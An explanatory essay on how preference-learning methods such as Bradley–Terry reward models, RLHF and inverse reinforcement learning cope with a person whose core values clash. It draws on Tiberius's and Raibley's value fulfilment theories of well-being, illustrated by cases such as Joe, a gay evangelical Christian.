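# Learning preferences when a person's core values are mutually inconsistent

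## What are inconsistent values, and what does preference learning do?

A person's core values are the things that matter most to them and that they plan their life around. People often hold core values that they cannot fulfil together. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius describes Joe, a gay evangelical Christian who deeply values his religious identity and his church. The church completely rejects his sexual identity, so if he also values a satisfying romantic relationship, his values conflict.

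Philosophers of well-being ask what would be good for Joe. Some of them defend value fulfilment theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they succeed over time by the standards of their own suitable values. Researchers in preference learning ask how to estimate what a person wants from their choices, comparisons, ratings, words or behaviour. Their methods are now part of how AI assistants are trained, and most of these methods assume that a person's wants fit one consistent ranking. Whether such a method could help Joe depends on what is inconsistent about him, and people use "inconsistent" to mean several different things.

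### Desires, preferences and values

To desire something is, roughly, to be drawn to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) groups craving gin, aiming at world conquest and wishing never to have been born together as desires, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether they are the same state of mind. A desire can be strong without mattering much. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) gives the example of a diner who may want the waiter to come back with the ketchup far more intensely than she wants anything related to her long-term goals. People can also have desires they wish they didn't have, such as an addicted smoker's desire for a cigarette.

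A preference is a comparison between one thing and another. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four everyday concepts of preference: enjoying one thing more, judging it better, favouring it (as in "racial preferences"), and choosing it. A judgment that one thing is better can be partial, based on some considerations, or total, based on every consideration the person thinks relevant. Hausman imagines Margaret Thatcher objecting to government health care on ideological grounds while wanting to bolster the National Health Service on political ones. She has to adjudicate between these two partial evaluations to reach a total one. Joe has partial evaluations too. A celibate life ranks above a life with a partner by the standards of his faith, but below it by the standards of his love life.

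Values are steadier than desires and play a larger part in how people run their lives. According to Tiberius, valuing something means having a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and seeing it as relevant to how one's life goes. A woman who values being a parent plans time for her child, enjoys that time, feels disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and considers her record as a parent when she asks herself how she is doing. In the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Tiberius's book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, valuing also includes a judgement that the thing is good in some way and that one therefore has a reason to pursue it.

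Raibley disagrees that valuing requires a judgement of worth. He thinks a person values something when they like, want, enjoy, approve of or love it and stably identify with that attitude. So someone can value finishing a marathon without any view on whether marathons have objective worth, and a repressed gay man who judges heterosexual intimacy to be worthwhile, but has no desire for it, does not value it. If Joe's church convinced him that marrying a woman would be good, Raibley would deny that this conviction made him value such a marriage. On Tiberius's account, the value would be incomplete at best, because Joe would lack the feelings and motivation.

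Tiberius describes core values as more important to a person, more central to their other values, or more likely to be valued at least partly for their own sake. These all come in degrees. If someone runs marathons only to stay fit, the value they place on running depends on the value they place on health, so health is closer to the core. Core values also tend to be very general, so a person can pursue "faith" or "meaningful work" only through a particular version of it, such as a specific church or trade.

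### What "inconsistent" can mean

Bob, another of Tiberius's cases, mainly values meaningful work and family life, which conflict because each takes so much time. Being a good father doesn't violate any standard of good work. In Joe's case, the values themselves seem to conflict, because what counts as success in his love life is a sin according to his church.

A test that the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1980 helps to separate the two cases. Marcus thought the usual standard for whether a moral code is consistent was far too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains that, under this standard, a code is inconsistent if there is any situation, actual or possible, in which a person cannot meet all its demands. A code that requires people to keep promises and prevent harm would then be inconsistent, because someone may have promised to return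 weapons to a man who now means to hurt innocent people. Even a code with a single principle would fail, since a person may owe the same thing to two others and be able to give it to only one of them.

Marcus borrowed her alternative from logic, where a set of sentences is consistent if they could all be true together. Likewise, a set of rules is consistent if there is "some possible world in which they are all obeyable", whatever happens in that world. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, quotes that definition and illustrates it with a criminal defence lawyer, who must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. These duties often conflict, but they never would in a world where clients told the truth under oath, so the rules are consistent. McConnell fairly adds that this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied.

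The test works for one person's values if we replace "obeyed" with "fulfilled". Bob's values pass it, because he could fulfill both if he had thirty hours in the day or a workshop at the end of the garden.

Whether Joe passes Marcus's test depends on how one specifies his values. If he values belonging to this congregation, with these people and this way of worship, he could fulfil all his values in a world where the church changed its teaching. But he may value living faithfully by a doctrine on which a gay man who lives as one faces eternal damnation, a belief that Tiberius imagines he may be unable to get rid of. Then no change in his circumstances would help, because the relationship would breach the faith in every possible world. So Marcus's test distinguishes values that compete for time or money from values whose own standards exclude each other, but only after someone has said what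 the values require. Almost anyone would pass if their values were described only in terms as general as "religion" and "love".

Marcus urged people to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. This is good advice for Bob, but it is useless to Joe on the stricter reading of his faith, because his conflict can end only if his values, or his understanding of them, change. Marcus also held that an unmet demand stays in force, so a person who rightly refuses to hand over the weapons has still broken a promise. Something similar seems true of values. A father who misses the recital for a deadline still values fatherhood, and his disappointment is part of the evidence that he does.

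### Preferences that no ranking can reproduce

Economists and decision theorists mostly talk about inconsistency in preferences, not values, and they mean something more exact. Their two standard requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets them out, concern the relation "at least as good as":

- Preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, the person holds that A is at least as good as B, or that B is at least as good as A, or both (in which case they are indifferent).
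- Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

Completeness and transitivity matter here because a person's preferences must have both properties before we can number the options so that A gets a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A to B.

The clearest failure of transitivity is a preference cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The encyclopedia's example has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one. Each preference makes sense by itself, but each depends on a different color, and no ranking of the boxes fits all three preferences.

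Many economists regard transitivity as a condition of rationality, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector has cyclic preferences, preferring stamp C to A, B to C, and A to B. She owns A, and a dealer offers her C, then B, then A, each time in exchange for the stamp she holds plus ten cents. She accepts all three trades and ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. The argument assumes that the options can be freely combined with money and that a person will always pay something for a swap she prefers, however much she has already paid. These assumptions are more plausible for stamps than for churches, and a critic can resist them.

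Failures of completeness are less obvious. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and may not think them equally bad either. A complete ranking can respect every preference this person has, but it must also add judgments where they have none. Sometimes the person could find a single answer with more information or thought. In other cases, several answers would be equally good, or the person has no common basis for comparing the options.

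Neither Bob nor Joe needs to have inconsistent preferences in this sense. Joe might always rank staying celibate in his church first, joining a church that accepts him second, and leaving religion third. Assigning these options the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would then represent all his choices among them. He would still have a value conflict, because his first choice leaves out something he values deeply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a decision with many aspects as a list of partial rankings, one for each aspect, and calls the list conflict-free when no two rankings put the same pair of options in opposite orders. Joe's list is not conflict-free, but his total ranking is consistent. The ornaments example shows that a cycle doesn't require a deep conflict either. A value conflict may well lead to cycles or gaps in a person's preferences if different values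 settle different comparisons, but we need evidence about that person to know whether it has.

### Learning scores from comparisons

The simplest way to learn someone's preferences is to show them two options at a time and record which one they pick. To turn the picks into a general estimate, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score, s, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

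P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose Bob is comparing two jobs, and a four-day post (A) has a score of 2 while a promotion with longer hours (B) has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the chance that Bob picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 would give about 95 per cent. The learner does the reverse, estimating the difference in scores from Bob's choices. If Bob picked A in 73 of 100 such comparisons, the best estimate would be the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is very close to 1.

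Scores carry over from one comparison to another, so nobody has to ask Bob the same question a hundred times. If a third job, C, has a score of 0, the model gives an 88 per cent chance that Bob would pick A over C, even if nobody has asked him about that pair. This convenience depends on assuming that his preferences fit on a single scale, which leaves no room for a stable cycle.

With many options, the learner looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For AI systems the options are usually pieces of text, too many to list, so engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, to compute a score for any text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to the score of every possible answer to a given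 question leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score means that an option is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. For someone like Joe, even the highest-scoring option may mean giving up something he cares about deeply.

The formula also includes a theory of mistakes. If Bob picks the promotion 27 times in 100, the model treats those picks as random departures from a fixed set of scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β measures how reliably the person picks what is best by their own standards. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. With two options of known utility and β set to 1, the rule is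 the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Learning goals from behaviour

People also reveal something about what they want through their behaviour, without being asked to compare options. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher records a person's behaviour, assumes that the person is pursuing some goal more or less well, and looks for a reward function (a rule that gives each situation or action a number) that would make sense of the behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the first formal definition to Russell in 1998. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. For Joe, these might be hours at church and evenings with a partner. The researcher looks for weights under which a planner would collect, on average, the same amount of each feature as Joe does. A great many reward functions fit. Even a reward of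 zero for everything fits, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because any behaviour is then as good as any other. One standard remedy, the maximum-entropy method, picks the most spread-out probability distribution over courses of action that still matches the observed averages. In that distribution, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a course of action becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. This applies the Boltzmann rule's idea of noisy choice to whole stretches of behaviour.

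### How AI developers use the scores

Learned scores became central to AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preference data, typically by having people compare answers, and train a reward model on that data. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

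Preference learning is now one stage of a longer training process. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of a good reply, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains it on problems whose answers can be checked. Human preferences matter most where answers can't be checked this way, as with tone, style and much advice. Some newer methods for these areas break a judgement into parts. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a list of criteria for each request and another to judge two answers by that list. The training target is still a single verdict on which answer people preferred.

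Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and disagreement between those people raises separate problems. Joe's difficulty would remain even if he were the only user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human feedback and newer variants that skip the separate reward model all assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. They also argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. If that is right, a method could predict every choice Joe makes without learning the values he is choosing between.

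That leaves three questions about using such methods on behalf of someone like Joe. Can they represent a conflict of values, or only the balance a person strikes on a given day? Can they infer a conflict from the data, distinguishing a man torn between two things from a man who mildly prefers one of them? And can they resolve it by working out what Joe should do, in a way that would be good for him?

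## How do value fulfilment theories treat core values that clash?

To judge whether a resolution of Joe's conflict is good for him, we need an account of what is good for him. Value fulfilment theorists base this account on Joe's own values, which is difficult when those values conflict. Valerie Tiberius and Jason Raibley have each developed a version of the theory, and more recently they have written one together. All the versions treat a deep clash of values as a problem for the person who has it, but they differ on why.

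### Tiberius's theory

Tiberius wants a theory of well-being between two rivals. On the first, well-being is getting what you actually want. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she objects that this leaves no room to ask whether a person with anorexia nervosa, who wants above all to be thin, would really benefit from being thin. On the second, things such as friendship and knowledge are good for everyone, whether or not they care about them, which makes it unclear why someone who doesn't care should take any interest in her own well-being. Values offer a middle way because they belong to a person's psychology, but people expect to have reasons for what they value, so they can also be wrong about what to value.

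Tiberius holds that valuing something combines emotion, motivation and judgement, and that each value comes with standards of success. Most of these standards are objective, in that believing you meet them doesn't mean you do. A man may think he is a good father while his children dread his coming home. The standards also vary from person to person. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor*, Tiberius describes one person who thinks valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level, and another who thinks it means appreciating other people's performances.

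To fulfil a value, a person must meet its standards and also go on caring about them. A violinist who reaches the concert hall years after losing interest in music has achieved something, but she hasn't fulfilled one of her values. So fulfilment requires some stability over time, although Tiberius adds that a person can also be too stable.

The theory also places conditions on the values themselves. Tiberius calls a value "appropriate" when it meets three of them, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes from her 2018 book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*:

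- The value suits the person's desires and emotions.
- The person endorses it on reflection.
- The person can fulfil it together with their other values over time.

The first two conditions concern a person's attitude to a single value. Someone who thinks of herself as a reader of great literature, but falls asleep over every classic novel, endorses a value that doesn't suit her. The third condition concerns the whole set of values, and it is the one Bob and Joe have trouble meeting. Oddly, if a person can't fulfil two values together, this condition doesn't specify which of them should change.

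Sometimes the person's other values settle that question. For someone with anorexia, thinness competes with physical and mental health and even with staying alive, which she must do to fulfil any of her values. Her own values therefore provide a reason to give up thinness. The Notre Dame review stresses that all criticism has to be internal in this way if the theory is to maintain that a person's good depends on their own point of view. A friend who thinks Joe's church is wrong about homosexuality can't rely on that alone, and would have to argue that Joe's life would go better by standards Joe accepts or could come to accept.

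If the third condition were all-or-nothing, hardly anyone would have appropriate values, because almost everyone's values compete for time. In the alumni interview, Tiberius describes appropriateness as an ideal that people can work towards, which suggests that it comes in degrees.

The last step is to assess fulfilment over a whole life. Values depend on one another, so their fulfilment can't simply be added up. A person may play the piano as her way of valuing music, so she would lose more than a hobby if she gave it up. Some values also matter more than others or support more of her other values. The best life for a person is the one with the most total fulfilment she can get, given her personality and circumstances.

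If well-being depends on long-term fulfilment, what someone values most today doesn't settle what is good for her. Tiberius's example is Dahlia, who puts all her time and money into fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she cares about. Tiberius thinks Dahlia sacrifices her well-being, because she gives up long-term fulfilment for what matters most to her at the moment. The Notre Dame reviewer isn't convinced. Perhaps Dahlia couldn't live with herself if she did anything else, in which case her devotion might give her as much fulfilment as any life open to her. Tiberius and the reviewer disagree about what Dahlia will value later, which neither she nor anyone else is in a good position to predict.

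### Bob: why half of each can be better than all of one

Tiberius gives several reasons why the theory doesn't tell Bob to put everything into whichever matters more to him, work or family. If both are important to him, he may get more total fulfilment by achieving each less fully. Extra hours also bring diminishing returns, since working all the time often doesn't lead to progress. Bob's other values, such as his health and his enjoyment of life, would suffer if he did only one thing, and he would probably then get worse at that one thing too.

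Diminishing returns favour a compromise, as an invented example shows. Suppose Bob's fulfilment from work is the square root of the share of his time he gives it, and likewise for family. If he gives everything to work, his total is 1 + 0 = 1. If he splits his time evenly, it is about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. A compromise is still best if one value matters more. If work counts twice as much as family, for example, the best split is 80 per cent for work and 20 per cent for family.

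Tiberius offers no such formula, and she would probably resist the precision. But the formula shows that her conclusion about Bob holds only if each of his values allows partial success and the first hours he gives to each value do more good than the last.

### Joe: when compromise doesn't work

Joe's values don't meet those requirements on the stricter reading of his faith. Suppose he fulfils his faith completely if he has no partner and not at all if he has one, while his love life follows the same square-root curve as before. Celibacy and a full relationship each give him a total of 1. Half a relationship, such as seeing a partner only at weekends, gives him 0.71. The kind of compromise that helps Bob therefore leaves Joe worse off than either celibacy or a full relationship would.

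Real faiths are rarely that stark. Joe could go on praying, reading scripture and visiting the sick whatever happened in his love life, and these would count for something by the standards of his religion. The more his faith consists of such practices rather than obedience on this one point, the more his situation resembles Bob's and the more a compromise can help him.

Tiberius says that a 2011 New York Times Magazine article, "Living the Good Lie", prompted her to think about such cases. She presents Joe's case as a paradigm of dysfunctional values, meaning core values that conflict. Neither his faith nor his wish for love is dysfunctional alone, and many people build good lives around either or both.

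On Tiberius's account, a friend who wants to help Joe needs to know what Joe's core values are, how well he is succeeding by them, and how likely his present course is to bring him high total fulfilment over time. The friend must also consider which changes Joe is capable of making. Tiberius says she would be inclined to talk him into joining a different church, but she then raises doubts about this advice.

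Joe may be unable to give up his belief in damnation. If so, he would still fail by the old standards every day in a new church, and it is hard to imagine the relationship going well under that kind of dread. Or perhaps romance doesn't matter much to him. A friend who sees a gay man without a partner might assume that he has a thwarted core value, when he only has a desire he can live with. Finally, the suggestion might show Joe that his friend has never understood his religion, and he would lose confidence in one of the few people he can talk to about this.

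Tiberius concludes that it is hard to know what to do for Joe. She counts this in the theory's favour, because such cases are difficult and the theory helps to explain why. A critic could object that any theory would look good if failing to give an answer counted in its favour. But Tiberius does identify facts that would change the advice, such as whether Joe can revise his belief in damnation and how much he cares about having a partner. Learning these facts would help someone work out what is good for him.

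### A set of good lives

Even if we knew everything about a person, we might not be able to identify one life as the best for them. According to Tiberius, the ideal for a person is a set of lives that contain roughly the same amount of value fulfilment, and a good life is any one of them.

One reason is that values are open to interpretation, and the same values can fit together in more than one way. A young woman who values meaningful work, friendship and enjoyment could find all three as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. The other reason is that fulfilment comes in units too large for us to rank whole lives by small differences. There is no sensible way to say, for example, that being a devoted teacher contains 2 per cent more fulfilment than being a devoted baker.

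Slightly longer holidays would make teaching the better choice if the two lives were exactly equal, but they may not settle the choice if the lives are only roughly equal. Even a person who knew everything about two roughly equal lives could reasonably neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, which the standard requirement of completeness rules out.

The set also changes as people live. Medicine and law may be equally good prospects for a student, but not for someone who has practised law for twenty years. Many people could live equally good lives with or without children, but once they have them, almost all of their best lives include those children being healthy and happy. Choosing between two equally good lives can therefore make the chosen one better, because the person acquires values and skills that fit it. Joe might now be able to live a good life either as a celibate member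 of his church or with a partner in a different church. After twenty years of one, the other might be much less good for him.

*Values as Stars to Steer By* (Matthews, 2019) quotes Tiberius's question about a person with several equally good possible lives: "how can we identify a path forward?" Tiberius answers that a theory of well-being can guide improvement without describing the destination in detail. What is good for someone now is whatever contributes to one of those lives. This helps when the same step leads towards several of them. Bob, for example, would benefit from better health in nearly all of his good lives. But it doesn't help Joe choose between steps that lead towards different lives.

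### Responses to a clash

Tiberius takes up the practical side of conflict at more length in her 2023 book for general readers, *What Do You Want Out of Life?* Publishers Weekly's *What Do You Want Out of Life?* (2022), a review of the book, lists three strategies for goals that clash: prioritise between them, give one up, or reinterpret what achieving them looks like. The Berger Institute's *The Problem of Conflicting Goals*, a report of a talk by Tiberius, has the same three. Her earlier work adds a fourth, which is to find a new means to the same value. So the theory allows for four responses:

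- Find new means. Jane, another of Tiberius's examples, values creativity and accomplishment but has dedicated herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. She could keep both values and practise an art she is better at. Bob could look for an equally meaningful job with shorter hours.
- Reinterpret a value. This changes what counts as success. Tiberius, in *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, suggests that someone in their twenties may define career success by raises and promotions, while someone near retirement may do better to define it by a small but meaningful contribution to a larger project.
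- Reorder values. Family might come first while the children are very young or the parents very old, and work might come first in between. Bob would still value both, but they would take turns.
- Let something go. In the talk, Tiberius mentions the goals of being perfect and of having everyone like you as ones a person could give up.

Some of these responses are much harder than others. Most of the things Tiberius suggests giving up are goals, which people adopt to serve their values and can often replace. Giving up a core value is much more difficult. In the alumni interview, she says people aren't likely to change the basic things that matter to them, so she puts more weight on changing the standards of success. The musician who can no longer play at a high level can still value music if she learns to value listening.

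The same act can be a different response to a clash of values, depending on what the person values. Suppose Joe starts attending a church that accepts gay members. If he mainly values worship and fellowship, he has found a new means to them. If he has come to believe that God never condemned relationships like the one he wants, he has reinterpreted his faith. If he mainly valued obedience to his old church's doctrine, he has given up a value that was central to his life.

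The requirement that people endorse their values on reflection also limits reinterpretation. Joe can't end his conflict by adopting whichever reading of Christianity suits him, because he has to find the reading credible, and its convenience gives him no reason to think it true. Bob has an easier time, since he doesn't have to revise his beliefs about God to decide that a good father can miss some football practices.

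### Raibley's first theory

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, starts with a simpler way of measuring welfare. Realising a current value is directly good for a person, provided that they do so knowingly and through their own activity, and failing to realise one is directly bad for them. Each benefit or harm is proportional to how important the value is to the person at the time. How well a period of life goes depends mainly on these benefits and harms, although many supporters of the approach also count pain and anxiety as directly bad.

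Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joe's faith has an importance of 10 and his love life an importance of 8. Realising both would give him a total of 18. If he can realise only one, his best option is to realise his faith and frustrate his love life, for a total of 10 − 8 = 2. The conflict lowers his total by 16 points, all of which come from frustrating his love life, and he loses nothing more for having values that clash.

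The words "at the time" matter because the importance Joe gives to each value can change. If he left his church and religion slowly came to matter less to him, frustrating that value would harm him less. So we can't tell which choice would be best for him just from how important each value is to him today. Raibley makes a similar point with a political dissident who values democratic reform above all else and protests knowing that the state will execute her. She acts on her highest value, but she would probably have realised far more of her values over a normal lifespan.

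### Lynn and Claudia

Raibley then tests this theory on two characters from other philosophers' work. Lynn, whom Nomy Arpaly invented, discovers that she is a lesbian and is deeply disturbed by it. Her desires conflict with her values and her sense of who she is, and the thought of acting on them scares her more than anything else. Her wish to avoid sex with women may be stable and well informed, and she may approve of it and regard it as a good reason for action. If so, Raibley's first theory implies that avoiding sexual relationships with women benefits Lynn and that accepting her sexuality would be bad for her.

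Daniel Haybron describes an attorney, Claudia, who prefers wealth and status to happiness and has plenty of both. Her work also makes her short-tempered, anxious and mildly depressed. She could be happy as a teacher or a painter, and she would regard either as worthwhile, but she wouldn't accept an average income and standing for any amount of happiness. Haybron stipulates that she hasn't made a mistake in reasoning or overlooked any facts. Since Claudia is realising most of what she values, the first theory implies that she is doing rather well.

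Claudia and Lynn each have a value that clashes with their own desires or feelings, but neither has to have two values that clash with each other. Claudia's wealth and status are compatible, and Lynn may have no other value that competes with her avoidance of women. The first theory gives no weight to Lynn's desires, because she doesn't identify with them, and little weight to Claudia's misery. Joe could have either kind of conflict. He has two clashing values if he values romance, but he is more like Lynn if he merely longs for a partner and regards the longing as a temptation.

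One response is that Lynn doesn't really hold the value she professes. Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias suggested something like this in 2010, arguing that a value which doesn't suit a person's emotional nature is likely to be unstable. Raibley answers that Lynn's value may be stable, since some people keep such commitments for life.

### Raibley's revision

To deal with these cases, Raibley asks why values matter to well-being at all. He answers that agents set goals, care about them and carry out plans to achieve them, and that values make this possible. Realising values is then the central part of functioning well as an agent, but not the only part. Raibley proposes that a person fares well to the degree that their life resembles a model of robust agency.

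Someone who fits the model realises their values and is stably disposed to do so, which takes physical and psychological health, good judgement and a fairly happy emotional condition. Their values are "jointly realisable", meaning that the person can achieve them together over time. Their values also respond to their experience of the world and of their own feelings. Anything that brings a person closer to this model is directly good for them, and anything that takes them further from it is directly bad.

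Having values that can be realised together therefore becomes part of faring well. Joe's conflict still hurts him by frustrating one of his values, but the incoherence of his projects now also counts against his well-being. Raibley thinks that people whose projects don't fit together, at one time or over the years, can't be functioning impressively as rational agents. Bob's projects clash less than Joe's, so he would presumably lose less.

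Responsiveness to experience is meant to explain what is wrong in Lynn's life. She keeps to her value even though it brings her no joy. Raibley borrows a distinction from psychology between "prevention" values, which people pursue out of a sense of obligation and which bring relief or security at best, and "promotion" values, which bring pleasure and excitement. Lynn has only prevention values in her sexual life. If she is secular and mainly fears what her family and friends will think, she is also ignoring evidence that many gay people live happy lives and that plenty of people would support her.

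Raibley concedes that a religious commitment might complicate the case, and Joe's does. Joe believes that something far more important than his happiness is at stake, so his sadness about being celibate is weak evidence that he is wrong to value celibacy. His church may even have told him to expect the sadness. An outsider who rejects the doctrine will say that Joe isn't responding to the evidence, and Joe will disagree. Nobody can use the requirement of responsiveness to decide between them without taking a view on the religion.

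Claudia, too, fails to adjust her values in response to her painful emotions. But Raibley admits that this failing may not be large enough for the theory to deny that she is faring well. She may keep up with changing markets, manage her moods and go on getting what she wants for decades. She would then come fairly close to the model of robust agency, and the theory would imply that she is faring well, though not superlatively, which Raibley finds unacceptable.

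So Raibley adds one more feature to the model, which is minimal conflict between a person's conscious values and their drives, desires and feelings. He argues that agency depends on both. Hunger and other drives prompt people to meet basic needs, and much useful thinking happens outside awareness. He therefore sees no reason to treat conscious values as the true self and everything else as something for it to control. When a person's values conflict with drives and feelings that can't easily change, as Lynn's do, he calls the incoherence "directly and intrinsically harmful".

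This gives Raibley the verdict he wants about Claudia, but a theorist could also reach it by keeping the first theory and giving much more weight to anxiety and depression, which many supporters already count as directly bad. Claudia would then fare poorly because she feels terrible, and the clash between her values and her feelings would cause the harm without being a second harm. Raibley would have to reply that something is still wrong when a person has the clash without the suffering.

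### Unconflicted values in the later versions

Tiberius made freedom from conflict part of the definition of well-being when she worked with the psychologist Colin DeYoung. *Value Fulfillment from a Cybernetic Perspective* (2022; abstract reprinted in Tiberius's *Books & Papers*) combines her theory with DeYoung's Cybernetic Big Five Theory of personality. Cybernetics is the study of systems that use feedback to steer towards goals, as a thermostat does, and both theories start from the idea of a person as a goal-seeking organism. DeYoung and Tiberius define well-being as the effective pursuit of "a set of nonconflicting values" that suit the person emotionally, motivationally and cognitively. Unlike other psychological theories of well-being, theirs has no list of goods that everyone needs, so two people with quite different values could fare equally well.

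The definition makes more sense as an ideal that people approach by degrees, which is how Tiberius treats appropriate values. Taken literally, it implies that Joe has no well-being as long as his values conflict, however much he achieves, which is implausible for a man with close friends and work he loves. Tiberius's theory already required that values suit the person. Fabian, who connects this requirement with psychological research on the self, quotes almost the same words from her about emotional, motivational and cognitive fit. The word "nonconflicting" gives the relations between a person's values the same standing as their fit with the person.

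Raibley and Tiberius have since written a chapter together, "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, which the University of Kansas described in April 2026 in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*. They propose that well-being means caring about things wholeheartedly or without conflict, and realising them through your own agency. Raibley told the university that caring about something without inner conflict, with feelings, judgements and motivations all aligned, is itself "directly good for you". On this view, having such values is good for a person even before they achieve anything.

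A person's attitudes towards each thing they value can align in this way even when the things themselves conflict. Bob can love his job and his children wholeheartedly and still not have enough time for both. Joe's position is worse because, if he accepts his church's teaching, he will judge a relationship to be sinful even while he wants and enjoys it. The clash between his faith and his love life then also divides his attitudes towards his love life, so he misses out on the direct good of valuing it wholeheartedly.

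### Is conflict bad in itself?

A hard case for all these versions is a person whose inner conflict doesn't stop him from fulfilling his values. The Notre Dame reviewer describes a strong-willed ascetic who lives by his principles and keeps his rebellious feelings under control. Suppose Joe becomes such a man: he no longer regards romance as one of his values and he serves his church well, but he still feels lonely most evenings. Is the conflict between his values and his feelings bad for him?

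The reviewer finds Tiberius's 2018 book ambiguous about why a mismatch between feelings and judgement matters. In some places she takes it as a sign that the person doesn't fully value the thing. Elsewhere she says that people "do better at meeting our aims" when their emotions, desires and judgements are more integrated. If harmony matters only because it helps people fulfil their values, then Joe the ascetic is doing well as long as his loneliness doesn't get in the way of that. The reviewer expects some readers to find this jarring. If feelings are instead the basis of our values, Joe's loneliness may be a sign that he values romance after all, in which case he simply has an unfulfilled value.

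Raibley's first theory gives roughly the same result as the first of these readings, minus something for the pain of loneliness. On his revised theory, the mismatch is bad for Joe in itself, even if he never wavers. The joint chapter's position is similar, since it holds that Joe would be better off if his feelings agreed with his judgement, whether or not he gained anything else from it. DeYoung and Tiberius's definition also implies that the mismatch makes Joe worse off, because pursuing a value that doesn't suit him emotionally doesn't fully contribute to his well-being.

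Conflicts between two values call for a different test. A pacifist might also care deeply about obeying the laws of his country, and die at ninety without ever being called up to fight. He fulfilled both values all his life. On Tiberius's account in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, it is hard to see what he lost. Raibley's revised theory gives some reason to think he was slightly worse off than he seemed, because it makes well-being depend partly on how a person would have fared in nearby circumstances. If conscription was a real possibility, his success was partly luck. On the joint chapter's account, he may have lost nothing, because a man can be wholehearted about both peace and the law until he is called up.

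These differences affect what counts as helping. If conflict is bad only because it prevents fulfilment, a four-day week could give Bob everything he needs, and a change benefits Joe only if it lets him fulfil more of what he values. If conflict is also bad in itself, Joe could benefit just from becoming less torn. On Raibley's revised theory, Joe's life would directly improve if he stopped wanting a partner, even if he went on living exactly as he does now.

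## Is a person always better off once the conflict is gone?

Value fulfilment theorists hold that, other things being equal, people are better off with values they can fulfil together. Joe's unhappiness strongly supports this view. But ending a conflict usually means caring less about something, and some philosophers argue that a person whose values conflict can live as well as one whose values don't, or better. Their arguments are strongest against later versions of the theory, which treat freedom from conflict as good in itself.

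### Frankfurt on the divided will

Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires and accept or reject them. Someone who accepts a desire as their own "identifies" with it and gives it some place in their priorities. If they reject it, it gets no place, however strong it is. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden desire to shoot the son he loves. He denies that this would give him even a weak reason to fire.

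A person is ambivalent, in Frankfurt's sense, if they identify with desires that oppose each other, and wholehearted if they don't. So an addict who hates his addiction can be wholehearted, because he identifies only with his desire not to take the drug, even when he gives in. Raibley and Tiberius ask for much more in their joint chapter, where being wholehearted means that feelings, judgements and motivations all agree. Lynn, who disowns her attraction to women, could be wholehearted by Frankfurt's standard while faring badly by Raibley's.

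Frankfurt also requires the opposition to be inherent. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* quotes a passage in which he excludes desires that conflict only because of circumstances. Bob isn't ambivalent, because a longer day would solve his problem. Joe is ambivalent on the stricter reading of his faith, provided he accepts his wish for a partner as his own.

Feldman and Hazlett list Frankfurt's reasons for calling ambivalence "a disease of the will". He argues that ambivalent people achieve less because they pull in contrary directions. He also thinks that opposed commitments are irrational in the way contradictory beliefs are, because they can't all succeed, and that there is no truth about what an ambivalent person really wants. Frankfurt is milder in the 2005 lectures, where he still thinks inner division threatens well-being but says that, except in extreme forms, the troubles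 it causes are too common to count as pathological.

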